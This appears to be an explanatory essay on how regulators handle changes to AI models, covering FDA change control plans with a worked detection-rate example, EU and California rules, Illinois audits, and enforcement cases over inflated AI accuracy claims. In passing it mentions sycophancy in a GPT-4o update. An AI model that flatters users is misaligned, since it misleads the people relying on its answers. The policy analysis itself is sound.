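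A company doesn't have to repeat parts of an old assessment that are still appropriate, such as tests done with a filter off when only the filter has changed. This avoids wasted work, but the company is the first to judge which results still apply.

The Code applies to models, not systems, but it asks companies to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. Loosening an important filter could therefore require a new report if the company had relied on that filter to argue that the model was safe. A change that sends some customers to a weaker model probably wouldn't require one, even if it made old benchmark scores useless to them.

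Abraham and Bucknall object that rules of this kind seldom tie words like "material" and "substantial" to measurable changes in behaviour. The Commission's guidelines include a rough threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and helps decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. It is a poor guide to changes in behaviour because editing a system prompt can change behaviour without any training. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose triggers based on changes in behaviour and in individual parts of the service. Some of these would require a retest, and the others would require only updated documentation or a log entry.

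### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more developed rules for updates to AI medical devices. A maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has instead allowed the maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

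The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and what result is acceptable. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. The requirement to assess them together is useful because changes can interact, as they did in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and it wants to retrain the software for a new make of scanner. Its plan might require a test on 400 new scans of patients with bleeding, and allow the update only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is at least 90%. The retrained software finds the bleeding in 372 scans, or 93%. The lower end of the interval is

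$$0.93 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times0.07}{400}} \approx 0.905$$

so the update passes. If the company had tested only 100 scans and again found 93%, the lower end would have been about 88%, and the update would have failed. A real plan would also limit false alarms, since software that reported bleeding in every scan would have a perfect detection rate.

The company can't use this plan to make the software look for tumours as well, because that would be a new use. The plan should also specify what happens when an update fails, so that the company can't keep retraining and retesting on the same 400 scans until one passes.

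The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. These rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

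A chatbot developer could write a plan of this kind for its filters. The plan might let the developer tighten the chemistry filter at any time, provided the new version wrongly blocked no more than 20 of 1,000 harmless test questions. The developer could use the same test to decide whether to keep an urgent repair. California already requires large developers to explain how they identify substantial changes, so their frameworks would be a natural place to publish such a plan.

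The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot as a whole. Software for brain scans does one task, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands. A plan tests only for problems its writers have thought of, and one based on OpenAI's release process for GPT-4o, for example, would have had no test for sycophancy. The FDA also reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it. California doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's criteria for reporting changes, so a developer could set them too loosely.

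### What the Illinois audits will check

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to check compliance with the whole section, which also contains the rules on transparency reports and misleading statements. An auditor may therefore have to compare a published summary with the underlying test results, which outsiders can seldom do.

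The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor must report its method, the kinds of information it reviewed and any material departures from the rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year.

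The Act doesn't require the auditor to retest the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer accurately summarised a poorly designed test. The auditor would check whether the tested snapshot was the one customers use only if they considered this part of checking the developer's statements.

The developer must publish the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and material that would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. These limits give the public more protection than METR had when OpenAI's staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a developer might still claim that an embarrassing test result was a trade secret.

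The state may not be able to check such a claim easily. DLA Piper points out that officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report, and the Act entitles them only to the redacted version. Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

Other governments are considering audits too. DLA Piper mentions a draft US bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar arrangement.

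### Who can enforce the rules

Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties over misleading statements or missing reports. A customer who relied on a misleading safety report would have to sue under another law. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so being found to have misled the public might hurt it more than the fine.

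These penalties apply only to large developers. The laws also forbid lower-revenue companies that train frontier models from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they set no civil penalty for those that do.

Consumer protection law can apply to claims about AI performance that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent tests on general text found it only 53% accurate, little better than guessing. According to the complaint, Workado built the detector for academic writing but sold it for wider use. The order requires the company to have reliable evidence for such claims.

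Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The company agreed that if it advertised such a measure again, it would explain what the measure meant and how it had calculated the result.

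Both cases concerned specific claims made to sell a product. A benchmark table in a launch announcement is also advertising, so similar arguments could apply, but a regulator would have to show that the table misled customers about something that mattered to them. That would be easier to show if a hospital bought software because of its advertised error rate than if someone chose a chatbot that had gained two points on a mathematics test.

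A regulator would also need to find out about the missing results, which may require an insider's help. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's Act has no such provision. Someone who prepares benchmark tables for marketing would probably have to rely on general whistleblower laws.
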